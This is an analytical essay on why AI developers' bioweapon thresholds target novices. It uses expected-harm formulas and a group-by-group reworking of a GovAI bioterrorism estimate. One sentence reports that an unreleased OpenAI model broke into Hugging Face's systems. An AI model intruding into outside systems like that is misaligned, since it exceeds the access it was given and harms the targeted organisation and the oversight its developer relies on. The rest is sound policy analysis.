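# Why AI weapons thresholds start at novices: the argument from the number of possible attackers

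## Weapons thresholds and the kinds of people they refer to

Companies that develop the most capable AI models publish safety frameworks, which are policies for handling the gravest risks from those models. A framework links what a model can do to the safeguards its developer must have in place. The large developers' frameworks cover chemical and biological weapons, and most set their first threshold for these weapons at the point where a model could significantly help a novice, meaning a person without specialist training in the relevant field. Help for experts, people with advanced hands-on training such as a doctorate in laboratory biology, is mostly covered at higher tiers. One reason people give for this order is that novices vastly outnumber experts, so helping novices adds more expected harm. This argument rests on several premises, some of which are hard to check.

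### How a threshold works

A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which the developer must have stated safeguards in place. Developers could have used other kinds of threshold, and *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which the large developers belong, compares the options. A compute threshold is a limit on the processing power used to train a model, which is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger. For an outcome-based threshold, the developer starts from a scenario, such as a non-expert making a biological weapon, and asks how much the model would contribute to it. A risk threshold is a ceiling on the likelihood or severity of the harm itself.

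The last of these is closest to what people care about, but it is the hardest to apply because estimates of future attacks are so uncertain. Developers have mostly settled on capabilities, which they can at least test. As a result, the wording of a threshold includes a judgement about risk. A developer that writes "novice" into its first threshold has taken a view on whose abilities matter most to the total danger, whether or not it has calculated that danger.

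The consequences of crossing a threshold vary by company and have changed over time. Anthropic sorted its safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force from May 2025 to February 2026, Anthropic could deploy a model that had passed a threshold once it had put the ASL-3 safeguards in place and confirmed in a follow-up assessment that the model did not need stronger ones. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. A model at High needs safeguards before release, and a model at Critical also needs them during development.

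The safeguards are of two broad kinds. Some limit what users can get out of the model. Anthropic's ASL-3 measures include classifiers (separate models that screen conversations for dangerous content), exemptions for vetted users, and payments to outsiders who find ways around the screening. Other safeguards protect the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make it work, because anyone who stole them could run the model without screening.

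Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026, and its thresholds now work less like automatic triggers. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, because if a careful developer paused alone, careless ones might set the pace. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, makes clear that Anthropic has kept the ASL-3 protections among the measures it plans to take regardless of competitors, so the practical difference for chemical and biological weapons looks small so far. The industry-wide recommendation for the lowest weapons tier is more demanding in form. Under it, a developer should argue convincingly that neither its products nor a theft of its weights would make a lone user or a fairly small team much more likely to cause a catastrophe.

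These frameworks began as voluntary and largely remain so, although the law has begun to address the same practices. OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework in May 2026 to show how its practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice, and said the *Preparedness Framework* was still the foundation of its approach.

### Uplift, and the people who might receive it

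Uplift is the increase in a person's chance of success from using an AI model, compared with the tools they would otherwise have. If 10 people in 100 can finish a difficult task with a search engine, and 15 in 100 can finish it with a model, the uplift is five percentage points, or a 50% relative increase. These descriptions of the same result can leave very different impressions, particularly when the starting chance is tiny.

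Whether a model crosses a threshold depends on the baseline as well as the model. OpenAI's 2025 wording uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline. Anthropic's wording of the same year used the online resources of 2023, while Amazon's referred to whatever research and tools are publicly available. If a developer compares each new model only with the slightly weaker ones already on the market, every release looks harmless while the total help available keeps growing. A fixed baseline year guards against this mistake. The Frontier Model Forum recognizes that advantage but doubts that a fixed year will work in the long run, as the surrounding risks change, and leaves the choice of baseline open. Anthropic's current text has no baseline year for its lowest weapons tier.

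Thresholds refer to three kinds of actor: novices, experts and state programmes. A novice is often someone with a basic science degree and no experience of the relevant work. An expert has a doctorate in a related field, or equivalent practice. A state programme has teams of experts and a budget, and the frameworks that include it place it in their upper tiers. The gap between novice and expert is wide. A laboratory technician with ten years of bench experience and no doctorate fits neither description well, and neither does a chemist who turns to biology.

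A model can give a novice knowledge, but an attack also requires things like access to a laboratory and materials, and the Forum warns that information alone may not overcome these practical obstacles. It therefore treats the novice threshold mainly as a prompt for further assessment or stronger safeguards. Crossing the threshold is evidence that lack of knowledge has become less of a barrier, but it is much weaker evidence about the other barriers.

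### The wording of the lowest tier

In its policy effective July 8, 2026, Anthropic sets its lowest chemical and biological weapons threshold at AI systems that can significantly help "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" create or obtain, and deploy, such weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic's example of a basic technical background is an undergraduate STEM degree. The tier's heading limits it to non-novel weapons, and a separate tier covers novel ones.

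This description of the novice has changed little over several revisions. The 2025 text also referred to people with basic STEM backgrounds, but it covered radiological and nuclear weapons too. It also gave more detail on how to imagine the novice, as someone with funding, up to a year to spend, and no specialised expertise at the start. Later changes have mostly been to other parts of the text. For instance, the May 2026 revision changed the threshold for novel weapons, according to Anthropic's version history (2026).

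OpenAI's lowest threshold for biological and chemical weapons is High. A model reaches it by giving novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that allows them to create known biological or chemical threats. "Counterfactual" means beyond the help they could have had anyway. A novice is "anyone with a basic relevant technical background."

That text comes from April 2025, and OpenAI is replacing it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. The rewrite was prompted by computer security problems rather than weapons. One unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and another, Astra, looked as if it might have reached the critical level for cyberattack ability. OpenAI was still judging models by the existing framework in *Path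 to Astra*, a post of September 1, 2026.

The Forum's brief gives Google DeepMind's wording from May 2025, which the company has since revised. Under that wording, a model met the threshold if it could "significantly assist a low-resourced actor with dual-use scientific protocols", and so substantially increase that actor's ability to cause a mass casualty event. Dual-use protocols are laboratory procedures with both peaceful and harmful uses.

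The three thresholds describe slightly different people. Anthropic's novice could be a software engineer, since any STEM degree seems to qualify. OpenAI's word "relevant" probably excludes software engineers but includes biology graduates. Google DeepMind's 2025 phrase described a person's resources rather than their training, so a biologist with a doctorate, working alone on savings, might count as low-resourced. In the same year, Anthropic asked its evaluators to picture a novice with money. Anyone arguing from the number of novices has to specify which of these groups they are counting. None of the three thresholds refers to the general public. Most adults have no technical degree, so a model that could bring only science graduates within reach of a weapon would not bring most people any closer to one.

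The harms also differ slightly. Anthropic's tier covers deployment of a weapon and requires that the damage could be catastrophic, while OpenAI's requires only the creation of a known threat, which appears easier to reach.

Despite these differences, the Forum reported in May 2025 that developers had converged on what it called a "non-expert uplift" threshold for biological risks. It found that the frameworks of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had slightly different versions of this threshold, which a model crosses if it significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with other available resources. Amazon's version covered anyone who was not a subject-matter expert, and Meta's covered small cells of people with low or moderate skill. All six frameworks covered novices, and several, but not all,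 also had tiers for experts.

Microsoft only partly fits this pattern. It has a tier for novices, which is why the Forum could count it, but its framework at the time began with experts. At the Medium level, a model gave someone with a doctorate some help in developing a known threat, and people with less training appeared only at higher levels. So there is firmer agreement that novice uplift matters than that it should come first.

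The companies' agreement is good evidence of what they believe but rather weak evidence that they are right, because they did not reach it independently. The Forum's members wrote the frameworks, and the brief came out of discussions among those members and the wider biosafety community. The agreed wording also relies on the term "significant" uplift, which nobody has defined. The Forum concedes that developers must use their own judgement about how much uplift is too much, so it is difficult to tell whether two companies with near-identical thresholds would act at the same point.

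Anthropic had to make that judgement in May 2025, when it activated its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time, for Claude Opus 4. It did so because it could no longer rule out significant uplift to people with basic STEM backgrounds, as it had for earlier models. It did not announce that the model had crossed the threshold. A developer who waits for proof that novices can build weapons with a model's help will wait too long, and the available tests give only indirect evidence. If safeguards start when the developer can no longer show that a model falls short of the threshold, then the kind of person named in the threshold also determines whose uplift the developer has to keep ruling out.

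### Expected harm

Judging whether helping one group is worse than helping another requires a common measure. The usual one is expected harm, which is the probability of each outcome multiplied by its damage, summed over all outcomes, typically for one year.

Suppose that each year a house has a 2% chance of a small kitchen fire, which would do $5,000 of damage, and a 0.1% chance of a fire that destroys it, which would cost $300,000. The small fire contributes 0.02 × $5,000, or $100, to the expected annual harm, and the large one contributes 0.001 × $300,000, or $300. The large fire therefore accounts for three-quarters of the $400 total, even though it will probably never happen.

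Now the owner installs a faulty heater that doubles the chance of the small fire and leaves the chance of the large one unchanged. The original $400 is the baseline risk, and the $100 that the heater adds is its marginal risk. A fault that doubled the chance of the large fire instead would add $300, because the large fire made up more of the baseline risk.

With weapons, the harm that AI adds is likewise marginal, but the probability of an attack has several parts. The actor pool is everyone who could attempt an attack with a real chance of success, given the help available to them. The intent rate is the share of those people who would seriously attempt a mass-casualty attack in a given year. The success rate is the share of those attempting it who would complete every technical and practical step. Severity is the damage done by a successful attack. Uplift can raise the success rate of people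 already in the pool, and it can also enlarge the pool by giving a real chance to people who had none.

A threshold written around novices rests on an assumption about how these quantities combine, and that assumption is not obviously right. An expert starts much closer to a working weapon, needs less help to finish one, and may be able to do more damage with it. A model might also become useful to experts well before it could carry a beginner through the whole task, in which case a developer watching only for help to novices would act late. Anyone defending the threshold therefore has to explain why help to novices should trigger safeguards before help to experts does.

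## The argument from numbers, premise by premise

The usual explanation starts from how few people could make such a weapon today. If a model could supply the expertise that everyone else lacks, far more people could attempt an attack. Even if only a tiny proportion of them tried, that may still be a worrying number of people.

### Published versions of the argument

In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Karnofsky (2024) imagined a model that could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. He pointed out that only a small percentage of people have the expertise to develop a given weapon of this kind, and even fewer also want to. Such a model would give any determined user an expert on call, greatly multiplying the number of people able to deploy a weapon. His example user had a college education, no deep relevant experience,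 and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend. He suggested that a chance of success above 10% for such a user might be high enough to call for safeguards. Whether a remote adviser could get a novice through the work was an open question, and he mentioned efforts under way to test it.

Karnofsky is married to the president of Anthropic and has disclosed financial exposure to both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He also helped develop the idea behind the companies' frameworks. He is therefore not a neutral source, but his reasoning is simple and doesn't depend on inside knowledge.

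In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (December 2024), Karnofsky made this capability one of six proposed "tripwires", his word for capability thresholds. He called it "basic" because it concerned the spread of existing kinds of weapon. A separate tripwire covered help to state programmes, whose engineered weapons might do much more damage than a natural pandemic. He did not rank one above the other. He also observed that AI companies had published their thresholds with little explanation of how they had chosen them, so anyone assessing the argument has to reconstruct part of it.

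Google DeepMind briefly explained its threshold for novices in *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024). A model would reach this level, called "bio amateur enablement", if it could significantly enable a non-expert to develop known biological threats. The company reasoned that many of these threats were out of non-experts' reach "because of lack of knowledge", so a model that filled the gaps could leave society much more vulnerable to "malicious amateurs." The framework also had a level for experts, which was numbered level 1 like the amateur level. Google DeepMind justified the expert level by how bad an attack could be rather than by who could attack, because a very small number of biological agents can do exceptional harm, and experts might enhance them or discover comparable ones.

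By April 2026 Google had a single level for severe harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), a model reaches this level if it helps "low to medium resourced actors" enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Expected harm, previously used to justify a threshold, is now part of its wording.

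In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, added that mass destruction requires both motive and ability, which may be negatively correlated. Someone who could release a plague today probably has a doctorate, a promising career and a lot to lose. Amodei argues that AI would "break the correlation between ability and motive" by giving a disturbed loner the skills of a trained virologist. He thinks an attack probably would not happen as soon as many people became able to carry one out, but he sees a serious risk of a major attack when the chances are "added up across millions of people" and a few years.

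Suppose that in a population of a million, 100 people have the ability to carry out an attack and 100 have the motive. If the two traits are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is 1,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.0001, or 0.01. A negative correlation makes it smaller still. If everyone gained the ability, all 100 people with the motive would have it, at least a 10,000-fold increase in the number with both, and any earlier correlation between the traits would no longer matter.

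Many terrorists are fairly well educated, which is some evidence against a negative correlation. Amodei answers that anyone who succeeds at a very difficult attack must be capable, even if most people with the motive are not. This is a good answer for successful, technically demanding attacks. It is weaker for terrorists in general, because most terrorist attacks require little skill and so do not select for education in the same way. In any case, his answer only removes an objection and gives no positive evidence that novices are more inclined to mass murder than biologists are.

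This argument predates the current generation of AI models. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, modelled a civilisation in which E people or groups have the means to end it, each with the same small annual probability P of doing so. Its median survival time is about 0.7/(E × P) years, so a million people with a one-in-a-billion chance each would give it about 700 years, and ten million would give it 70. He suggested extending the model by adding up subpopulations with different values of E and P, which a comparison of novices with experts requires. Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), called the few who would destroy civilisation even at great harm to themselves the "apocalyptic residual". If only one actor in a million has such motives, the danger is small while few actors have the means, but grows large once the means are widespread.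 Both writers were considering the devastation of civilisation, which is a much higher bar than a mass-casualty attack, and neither measured the small probability on which his conclusion depends.

### The formula

To compare novices with experts, give each group four quantities. N is the number of people in the group, r is the intent rate, s is the success rate and d is the severity of a successful attack. Then

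expected annual harm = the sum, over all groups, of N × r × s × d.

N × r is the number of serious attempts in a year. Multiplying that by s gives the number of successful attacks, and multiplying again by d gives the damage, for example in deaths. N counts everyone in the group, including people who would currently have no chance of success. Their s is zero, so they add nothing to the total and are not yet part of the actor pool.

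Other researchers have used much the same breakdown. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) divides the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism into attempt rate, success rate and severity. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) multiply the annual number of attacks by the probability of success and the harm per success, then subtract the harm that would have occurred without AI. They tried to use this formula to derive common numerical thresholds for the industry, but concluded that the evidence on biological weapons was too limited to support one. For now, the formula is more useful for finding disagreements than for settling them.

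A model could change any of these quantities except N. It might encourage more people to try, or lead them to more destructive weapons. The argument from numbers is about ability, so it concerns the change in the success rate, written Δs. The harm that a model adds to one group's total through ability is

N × r × Δs × d.

Δs has a ceiling. An attack has several stages, all of which must succeed, so Anterola and colleagues calculate the success rate for this kind of task by multiplying the probabilities of the stages. Suppose there are two stages, one depending on knowledge and the other on practical matters such as facilities and materials. If a novice has a 1% chance at each, the overall chance is 0.01%. A model that raised the chance at the knowledge stage to 100% would raise the overall chance to 1%, a hundredfold increase, but more knowledge could not raise it further. Karnofsky accepts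 a version of this point when he says that strict enough controls on materials and technologies might make these weapons infeasible even for someone with expert help.

The formula also adds up a huge number of tiny probabilities, which is valid under certain conditions. Let p = r × s be the chance that a given person carries out a successful attack this year. The chance that this person does not is 1 − p. If people act independently, the chance that none of N people does is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one successful attack is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

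When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is very close to −p, an approximation that Sotos also uses, so (1 − p)^N is close to e^(−Np). If Np is small too, e^(−Np) is close to 1 − Np, and the chance of at least one attack is close to Np. With 300 million people and an annual chance of one in ten billion each, Np is 3% and the exact answer is 2.96%. Over ten years, the chance of at least one attack is about 26%.

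If the individual chance were one in a hundred million, Np would be 3. This is the expected number of attacks, not a probability, and the chance of at least one attack would be about 95%. Doubling the number of potential attackers therefore roughly doubles the chance of an attack only while that chance is small. Once an attack is likely, adding attackers still raises the expected number of attacks but hardly changes the chance of at least one.

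The assumption that people act independently is questionable. Bostrom suggests that a first attack would make the idea prominent everywhere, so attacks might come in clusters. Clustering would change the chance of a year without attacks, but the expected number of attacks would still equal the sum of the individual chances, provided that each person's chance accounts for possible imitation.

### When novices contribute more

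Using n for novices and e for experts, a model adds more expected harm through novices when

Nₙ × rₙ × Δsₙ × dₙ > Nₑ × rₑ × Δsₑ × dₑ.

Rearranging gives the break-even condition:

(Nₙ × rₙ) / (Nₑ × rₑ) > (Δsₑ × dₑ) / (Δsₙ × dₙ).

The argument from numbers is that one ratio is larger than another. The first is the number of novices who would attempt an attack for every expert who would. The second is the harm a model adds per expert attempt, divided by the harm it adds per novice attempt.

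A toy example shows how large the left side might be. Suppose one person in a million would try to kill millions of people if given the opportunity. There are about 300 million Americans, of whom perhaps 200,000 have a doctorate in biology. That makes 300 willing novices and 0.2 willing experts, or one willing expert for every five countries the size of the United States. For help to experts to matter as much as help to novices, it would have to add 1,500 times as much harm per attempt.

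The figure of 300 is the number of people who would attempt an attack if they could, not a forecast of annual attempts, and it comes from a guess at how common such people are. The guess does not affect the ratio of willing novices to willing experts unless the two groups differ in intent. If the true rate were one in a hundred million for both groups, there would be 3 willing novices and 0.002 willing experts, and the ratio would still be 1,500. If biologists were ten times as likely as other people to attempt an attack, the ratio would fall to 150, and if they were a tenth as likely, it would rise to 15,000.

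A 1,500-fold advantage may be within reach because it is the product of two advantages that could each be large. In an invented example, a model raises novices' success rate from zero to 0.1% and experts' from 20% to 30%, and an expert's attack does ten times as much damage as a novice's.

| | Willing people | Success rate without the model | Success rate with it | Damage per success | Baseline harm | Harm added |
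|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 300 | 0% | 0.1% | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Experts | 0.2 | 20% | 30% | 10 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

An expert's success rate rises 100 times as much as a novice's, and an expert's attack does 10 times as much damage, so the added expected harm per expert is 1,000 times as large. Novices still account for more of the total added harm, but not by much. If an expert's attack did 20 times as much damage, experts would account for more.

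There is little evidence about the real values. Google says that actors with low to medium resources would probably receive the most uplift, but its framework gives no figures. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that states and similarly resourced groups may gain relatively less because they can already do so much. Yet even a modest gain could matter more in absolute terms when a group can combine it with specialist staff and advanced infrastructure. This could make the right-hand side of the condition large, although the reasoning applies better to an organised programme than to a biologist working alone.

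The left-hand side is also less certain than it looks. The 300 million in the toy case include children, while the novices in companies' thresholds are mostly people with some technical education. If only 30 million people qualified, the ratio would be 150. The number of experts depends even more on the definition. Karnofsky cites congressional testimony that about 30,000 people could assemble one well-known type of virus, and notes that others might think the number is lower. Sotos used scientific publications as a proxy and found that more than 1.5 million people had written at least one paper involving genetic techniques over eight years, while about 180,000 had written five or more. The largest of these counts is about 50 times the smallest. For chemical weapons, Karnofsky thinks a higher share of the population could already produce one, which would leave a model less room to enlarge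 the pool.

Redrawing a group can also change its average uplift, Δs. Suppose that the 270 million Americans outside the narrower group of novices would gain nothing from the model. Leaving them out divides N by ten but multiplies the average Δs by ten, so the novices' total contribution stays the same. A ratio of 1,500 or 150 therefore means very little unless the uplift estimate covers the same people as the headcount. Someone who counts the whole population as novices but takes the uplift from a test on science graduates exaggerates the danger from novices.

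### Baseline risk and marginal risk

In the invented example, experts pose all of the baseline risk, because novices cannot succeed without the model. With the model, experts are still the larger danger, at 0.6 units of expected harm compared with 0.3 for novices. But novices account for 60% of the harm that the model adds.

The argument from numbers is about this added harm, so it can hold even if experts pose the greater danger overall. A historical record in which capable people carried out the worst attacks does not refute it either, because that record mostly reflects how often attackers succeeded without AI. The record can still be relevant as evidence about intent and severity, which also affect marginal risk.

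For anyone who already has some chance of success, the added harm depends on the baseline, as it did with the faulty heater. The experts in the table have a baseline of 0.4, so a 50% increase adds 0.2 units. If the novices had started with a one-in-a-million chance and the model had tripled it, they would have added only 0.0006 units, less than 1/300 of what the experts added.

### The premises

Written out in full, the case for setting the first threshold at novices has six premises:

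1. There are far more novices than experts.
2. The intention to carry out a mass-casualty attack is not much rarer among novices than among experts.
3. Lack of skill is what now prevents willing novices from succeeding.
4. AI substantially raises their success rate.
5. Their attacks would be comparable in severity to those of experts.
6. The first threshold belongs where marginal risk is greatest.

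The premise about the number of novices is the best supported, despite the trouble with definitions, because most people are not experts under any reasonable definition of the word. The published statements focus on different parts of the rest of the argument. Google DeepMind asserted in 2024 that lack of knowledge was the obstacle, Karnofsky explained how AI might remove it, and Amodei argued that motive is, if anything, more common among people without the ability. Amodei also discusses at some length whether disturbed individuals would choose this kind of attack, and regards doubt on that point as the best objection to his view.

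Some of these premises can be partly wrong without much effect on the conclusion, because the quantities multiply. With the toy case's headcounts, even if novices' attacks were a tenth as severe as experts', experts would still need 150 times the gain in success rate to match the novices' total. Errors in the premises about skill and AI assistance matter more. If willing novices are stopped by a lack of materials or patience, and a model cannot help with either, then Δs is close to zero for them, and the product stays close to zero even with 300 million people.

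Karnofsky, Google DeepMind and Amodei do not compare the harm a model would add through novices with the harm it would add through experts. Amodei comes closest in a footnote that describes preventing mass destruction as "defending against the most numerous threats", but he is contrasting small actors with powerful ones such as states. He also accepts that AI might enable experts to do more damage. All three give good reasons for having a threshold for novices. To justify putting that threshold first, someone also has to work out how much harm a model would add through experts, as GovAI has tried to do in an estimate with three groups of attackers.

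Unlike the other premises, the sixth concerns the purpose of a first threshold, so no estimate of N, r, s or d could establish it. Karnofsky's criteria for a tripwire were broader than marginal risk. The possible damage had to be very high, with at least a realistic chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion. The safeguards had to be difficult enough to need preparation, because a company can adopt easy ones immediately. And the capability had to be one that might emerge fairly soon. If models become useful to experts first, this last criterion could favour a threshold for experts, even if novices would eventually account for most of the added harm.

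## An estimate with three groups of potential attackers

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) provides most of the numbers needed for such a comparison for one kind of attack. Luca Righetti, a researcher at GovAI, wanted to know what the results of capability tests imply about risk, such as how much more likely an epidemic would be if a trial found that AI enabled many more science graduates to make a virus. He divided potential attackers into three groups by education and estimated how many people each group contains, how many would try, and how many would succeed. He did not ask which group a first threshold should cover, but his estimates are detailed enough to show where the added harm comes from.

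### Scope and inputs

Righetti considered only "lone wolf" attacks, carried out by one to five people not directed by a terrorist organisation or a state, in which the attackers release a contagious virus they made themselves. The release counts as an epidemic if it kills more than 10,000 people within three years.

He made this choice because epidemics can kill far more people than most other biological attacks, and because lone actors are among the people least able to succeed today, so AI has more room to make a difference. The second reason makes sense in a study of marginal risk, but the estimate therefore cannot show whether AI adds more harm through lone novices or through organised groups. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* gives some reason to worry about organised groups, because they can pool skills and equipment and so act on information that a lone actor would get stuck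 trying to put into practice. It also treats insiders as a distinct danger, since they can bypass the checks and monitoring that stop outsiders. Righetti suggests reading his result as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI of a given ability.

For each group, the estimate multiplies six numbers. The first is the number of people. The second is the laboratory success rate, the share who could make a known virus in a working laboratory if nobody interfered. The third is the operational success rate, the share of those people who would also overcome the obstacles outside the laboratory. The fourth is the intent rate, here the share who would put at least a month's work into such an attack in a given year. The last two are the chance that a released virus takes off and the number of deaths if it does. In the earlier notation, s is the product of the two success rates, and d is the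 product of the last two numbers.

Worldwide, the three groups are about 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology, 20 million with a bachelor's degree in a STEM subject, and 200 million others, counting only people who could afford the equipment. Righetti estimated these figures from American degree statistics, adjusting for age, wealth and the rest of the world. His 90% ranges are fairly narrow for this subject (40,000 to 400,000 for the PhDs, for example). The other two groups together outnumber the PhDs by about 1,470 to one, which happens to be almost the same ratio as in the toy case with 300 million Americans.

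The success rates are much less certain. Righetti puts laboratory success at 20% for PhDs, 1% for STEM graduates and 0.1% for everyone else. The experts he interviewed disagreed strongly. Some thought even a PhD would struggle outside their own specialism, while others thought most novices could manage with online resources. An earlier panel gave highly skilled people a 55–75% chance and novices 0–5%. A calculation from survey answers gave 11% for PhDs and 1% for graduates.

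Success depends partly on how long people keep trying. Righetti estimates that of those who put in one month, 32% would continue for three months and 8% for a year. On the survey's figures, people who spend at least a year on the work account for about 63% of the graduates expected to succeed without AI.

He estimated that 0.3 per million PhDs, 0.03 per million graduates and 0.01 per million others would intend an attack each year, based mainly on past attempts at related attacks and on other rare kinds of violence. He assumed that a virus from any of the groups would have a 20% chance of spreading widely and would kill about 2.5 million people if it did.

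### Results with and without AI coaching

Righetti estimates that, without further help from AI, about 89,000 people could make a virus and overcome the operational obstacles. He puts the annual chance of an epidemic from a lone-actor attack at 0.15%, with a 90% range of 0.02% to 1.4%, and the expected deaths at 2,000 a year, with a range of 146 to 35,000.

He then imagines AI that has passed two tests. In the first, a randomised trial, access to AI raises by 10 percentage points the share of STEM graduates who complete the laboratory work within three months. In the second, AI helps graduates write attack plans that a panel of judges rates satisfactory. Developers have added no safeguards in this scenario, because its purpose is to show what safeguards might be worth.

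With this AI coaching, about 981,000 people could do it, 11 times as many as before. The annual chance of an epidemic rises to about 1% (range 0.15% to 13%), and expected annual deaths rise to 14,000 (range 1,200 to 305,000). The extra 12,000 deaths amount to about $100 billion a year at the value the US government places on a life in cost-benefit analysis. Righetti concludes that this would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which includes the death or grave injury of thousands of people.

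The ranges with and without coaching overlap heavily, but the overlap is weak evidence about whether coaching raises the risk, because much of the uncertainty is common to both cases. For example, if more PhDs want to start epidemics than he thinks, the risk is higher with or without coaching. His range for the increase is 0.1 to 10 percentage points, so he is fairly confident that coaching would raise the risk but very unsure by how much.

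The reported death figures also understate expected harm, because Righetti reports the median of many simulations. Expected harm is the average, which a few enormous epidemics pull up. This is also why multiplying the central inputs gives about 4,000 deaths a year at baseline and 28,000 with coaching, twice the reported figures. If the simulated results are roughly lognormal, as many of his inputs are, the average would be around four times the median. Using the average would raise the total but probably affect the division between groups much less, since the widest uncertainty, over intent, spans a factor of 100 for both PhDs and graduates.

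### The split by group

Righetti's headline results are totals for all three groups. The split below comes from multiplying his rounded inputs and is not his own result. It leaves out take-off and deaths because he assumed these were the same for everyone.

At baseline, 20% of the 150,000 PhDs, or 30,000, could make a virus. Of those, 67%, or 20,100, could also carry out the rest of the attack. With an intent rate of 0.3 per million a year, that makes 0.006 releases a year, or about six every 1,000 years. The other rows work the same way.

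| Group | People | × laboratory success | × operational success | × intent rate, per million a year | = releases per 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhDs, baseline | 150,000 | 20% | 67% | 0.3 | 6.0 |
| PhDs, with AI coaching | 150,000 | 40% | 67% | 0.3 | 12.1 |
| STEM graduates, baseline | 20 million | 1% | 26% | 0.03 | 1.6 |
| STEM graduates, with AI coaching | 20 million | 11% | 26% | 0.06 | 34.3 |
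| Others, baseline | 200 million | 0.1% | 26% | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Others, with AI coaching | 200 million | 1% | 26% | 0.02 | 10.4 |

The totals are 8.1 releases per 1,000 years at baseline and 56.8 with coaching. If each release has a 20% chance of starting an epidemic, the annual risk of an epidemic is 0.16% at baseline and 1.14% with coaching. Righetti reports 0.15% and 1.05%, so the rounded inputs reproduce his results reasonably well.

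PhDs make up less than a thousandth of the people but account for 6.0 of the 8.1 baseline releases, or 74%. In one of his tables, Righetti gives separate baseline attack rates of 0.35% a year for PhDs, 0.1% for graduates and 0.05% for others, which would make the PhDs' share 70%.

Coaching adds 6.0 releases per 1,000 years through PhDs, 32.8 through graduates and 9.9 through others, so PhDs account for only 12% of the 48.7 total. As in the earlier invented example, most of the increase comes from novices. Here, though, novices also become the larger danger overall, because PhDs account for only 21% of all releases with coaching.

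Most of the added risk comes from STEM graduates, even though the others outnumber them ten to one. That fits the companies' thresholds, which mostly specify a technical background.

The two non-expert groups add 42.6 releases, 7.1 times as many as PhDs add. For help to experts to matter as much as help to everyone else, an expert's release would therefore have to do about seven times as much damage on average. If novices' releases take off 20% of the time, experts' releases can take off at most five times as often, so the epidemics they cause would also have to be deadlier.

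A factor of seven is small in this field. One of Righetti's reviewers expected PhDs to be able to cause two to three orders of magnitude more harm than graduates. At the low end of that estimate, a factor of 100, PhDs would add about 14 times as much harm as the non-experts. This is one person's guess, but Righetti also suggested that future work should examine whether more sophisticated attackers would cause deadlier epidemics. His separate scenario in which AI helps to find more dangerous viruses doesn't answer that question, because it raises severity equally for all three groups.

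The summary tables label the operational success rate as the share of people who "would still be caught or stopped", but Righetti uses it as the share who succeed, and when deriving it he argues that PhDs would do better than novices. Anyone who repeated the calculation using the label's literal meaning would be assuming that the authorities stop PhDs at least twice as often as novices. They would get an epidemic risk with coaching of at least 2.4% a year, more than double the published result, and a break-even figure of around 40 instead of seven.

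The values also vary a little. The non-experts' operational rate is 33% in the executive summary and 26% in the detailed tables, and an upward adjustment to 50% appears in the accompanying text. The sevenfold ratio is based on 26%. Using 33% would make it about nine, and 50% would make it about 14. Laboratory success for the "others" is 0.1% in some tables and 0.05% in another, which makes almost no difference.

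### Which assumptions carry the result

AI coaching changes only two of the six parameters, laboratory success and intent. Operational success stays the same even though half of the scenario concerns operational help. Righetti assumes that AI makes planning easier, but that this is roughly offset because the people who now succeed in the laboratory are less exceptional than the few who could before, and so more likely to make mistakes elsewhere.

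The 10-point gain for graduates is assumed, since it is the trial result he asks readers to imagine. He doubles the figure for PhDs from 20% to 40% because he judges that AI capable of coaching graduates would probably help PhDs too, though to a smaller degree. He also doubles the intent rate for graduates and others, because more people might try once they know that AI greatly improves their chances, but he leaves the PhDs' intent rate unchanged.

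These results depend heavily on this last assumption. If the intent rates do not change, coaching raises releases by graduates to 17.2 per 1,000 years (572,000 × 0.03 per million) and releases by others to 5.2 (520,000 × 0.01 per million). The two groups then add 20.3 releases instead of 42.6, and the ratio to PhDs falls from 7.1 to 3.4. The epidemic risk with coaching would be about 0.7% a year.

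The argument from numbers is about ability, so 3.4 is arguably the fairer test of it. Treating the groups differently is defensible, since graduates' chances in the laboratory rise elevenfold in the scenario and PhDs' only double. But if the existence of a capable AI coach made the idea of an attack more prominent, PhDs might also be more willing to try. Doubling their intent rate along with everyone else's lowers the ratio to 2.4.

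| Change to the scenario | PhDs' share of the added risk | Break-even severity ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 7.1 |
| Intent rates stay at baseline | 23% | 3.4 |
| Intent doubles for PhDs too | 30% | 2.4 |
| Every PhD succeeds in the laboratory | 36% | 1.8 |
| Every PhD succeeds in the laboratory, and intent rates stay at baseline | 54% | 0.8 |
| Graduates gain 3 points instead of 10, and others gain in proportion | 30% | 2.4 |
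| Graduates gain 3 points, others in proportion, and intent rates stay at baseline | 50% | 1.0 |

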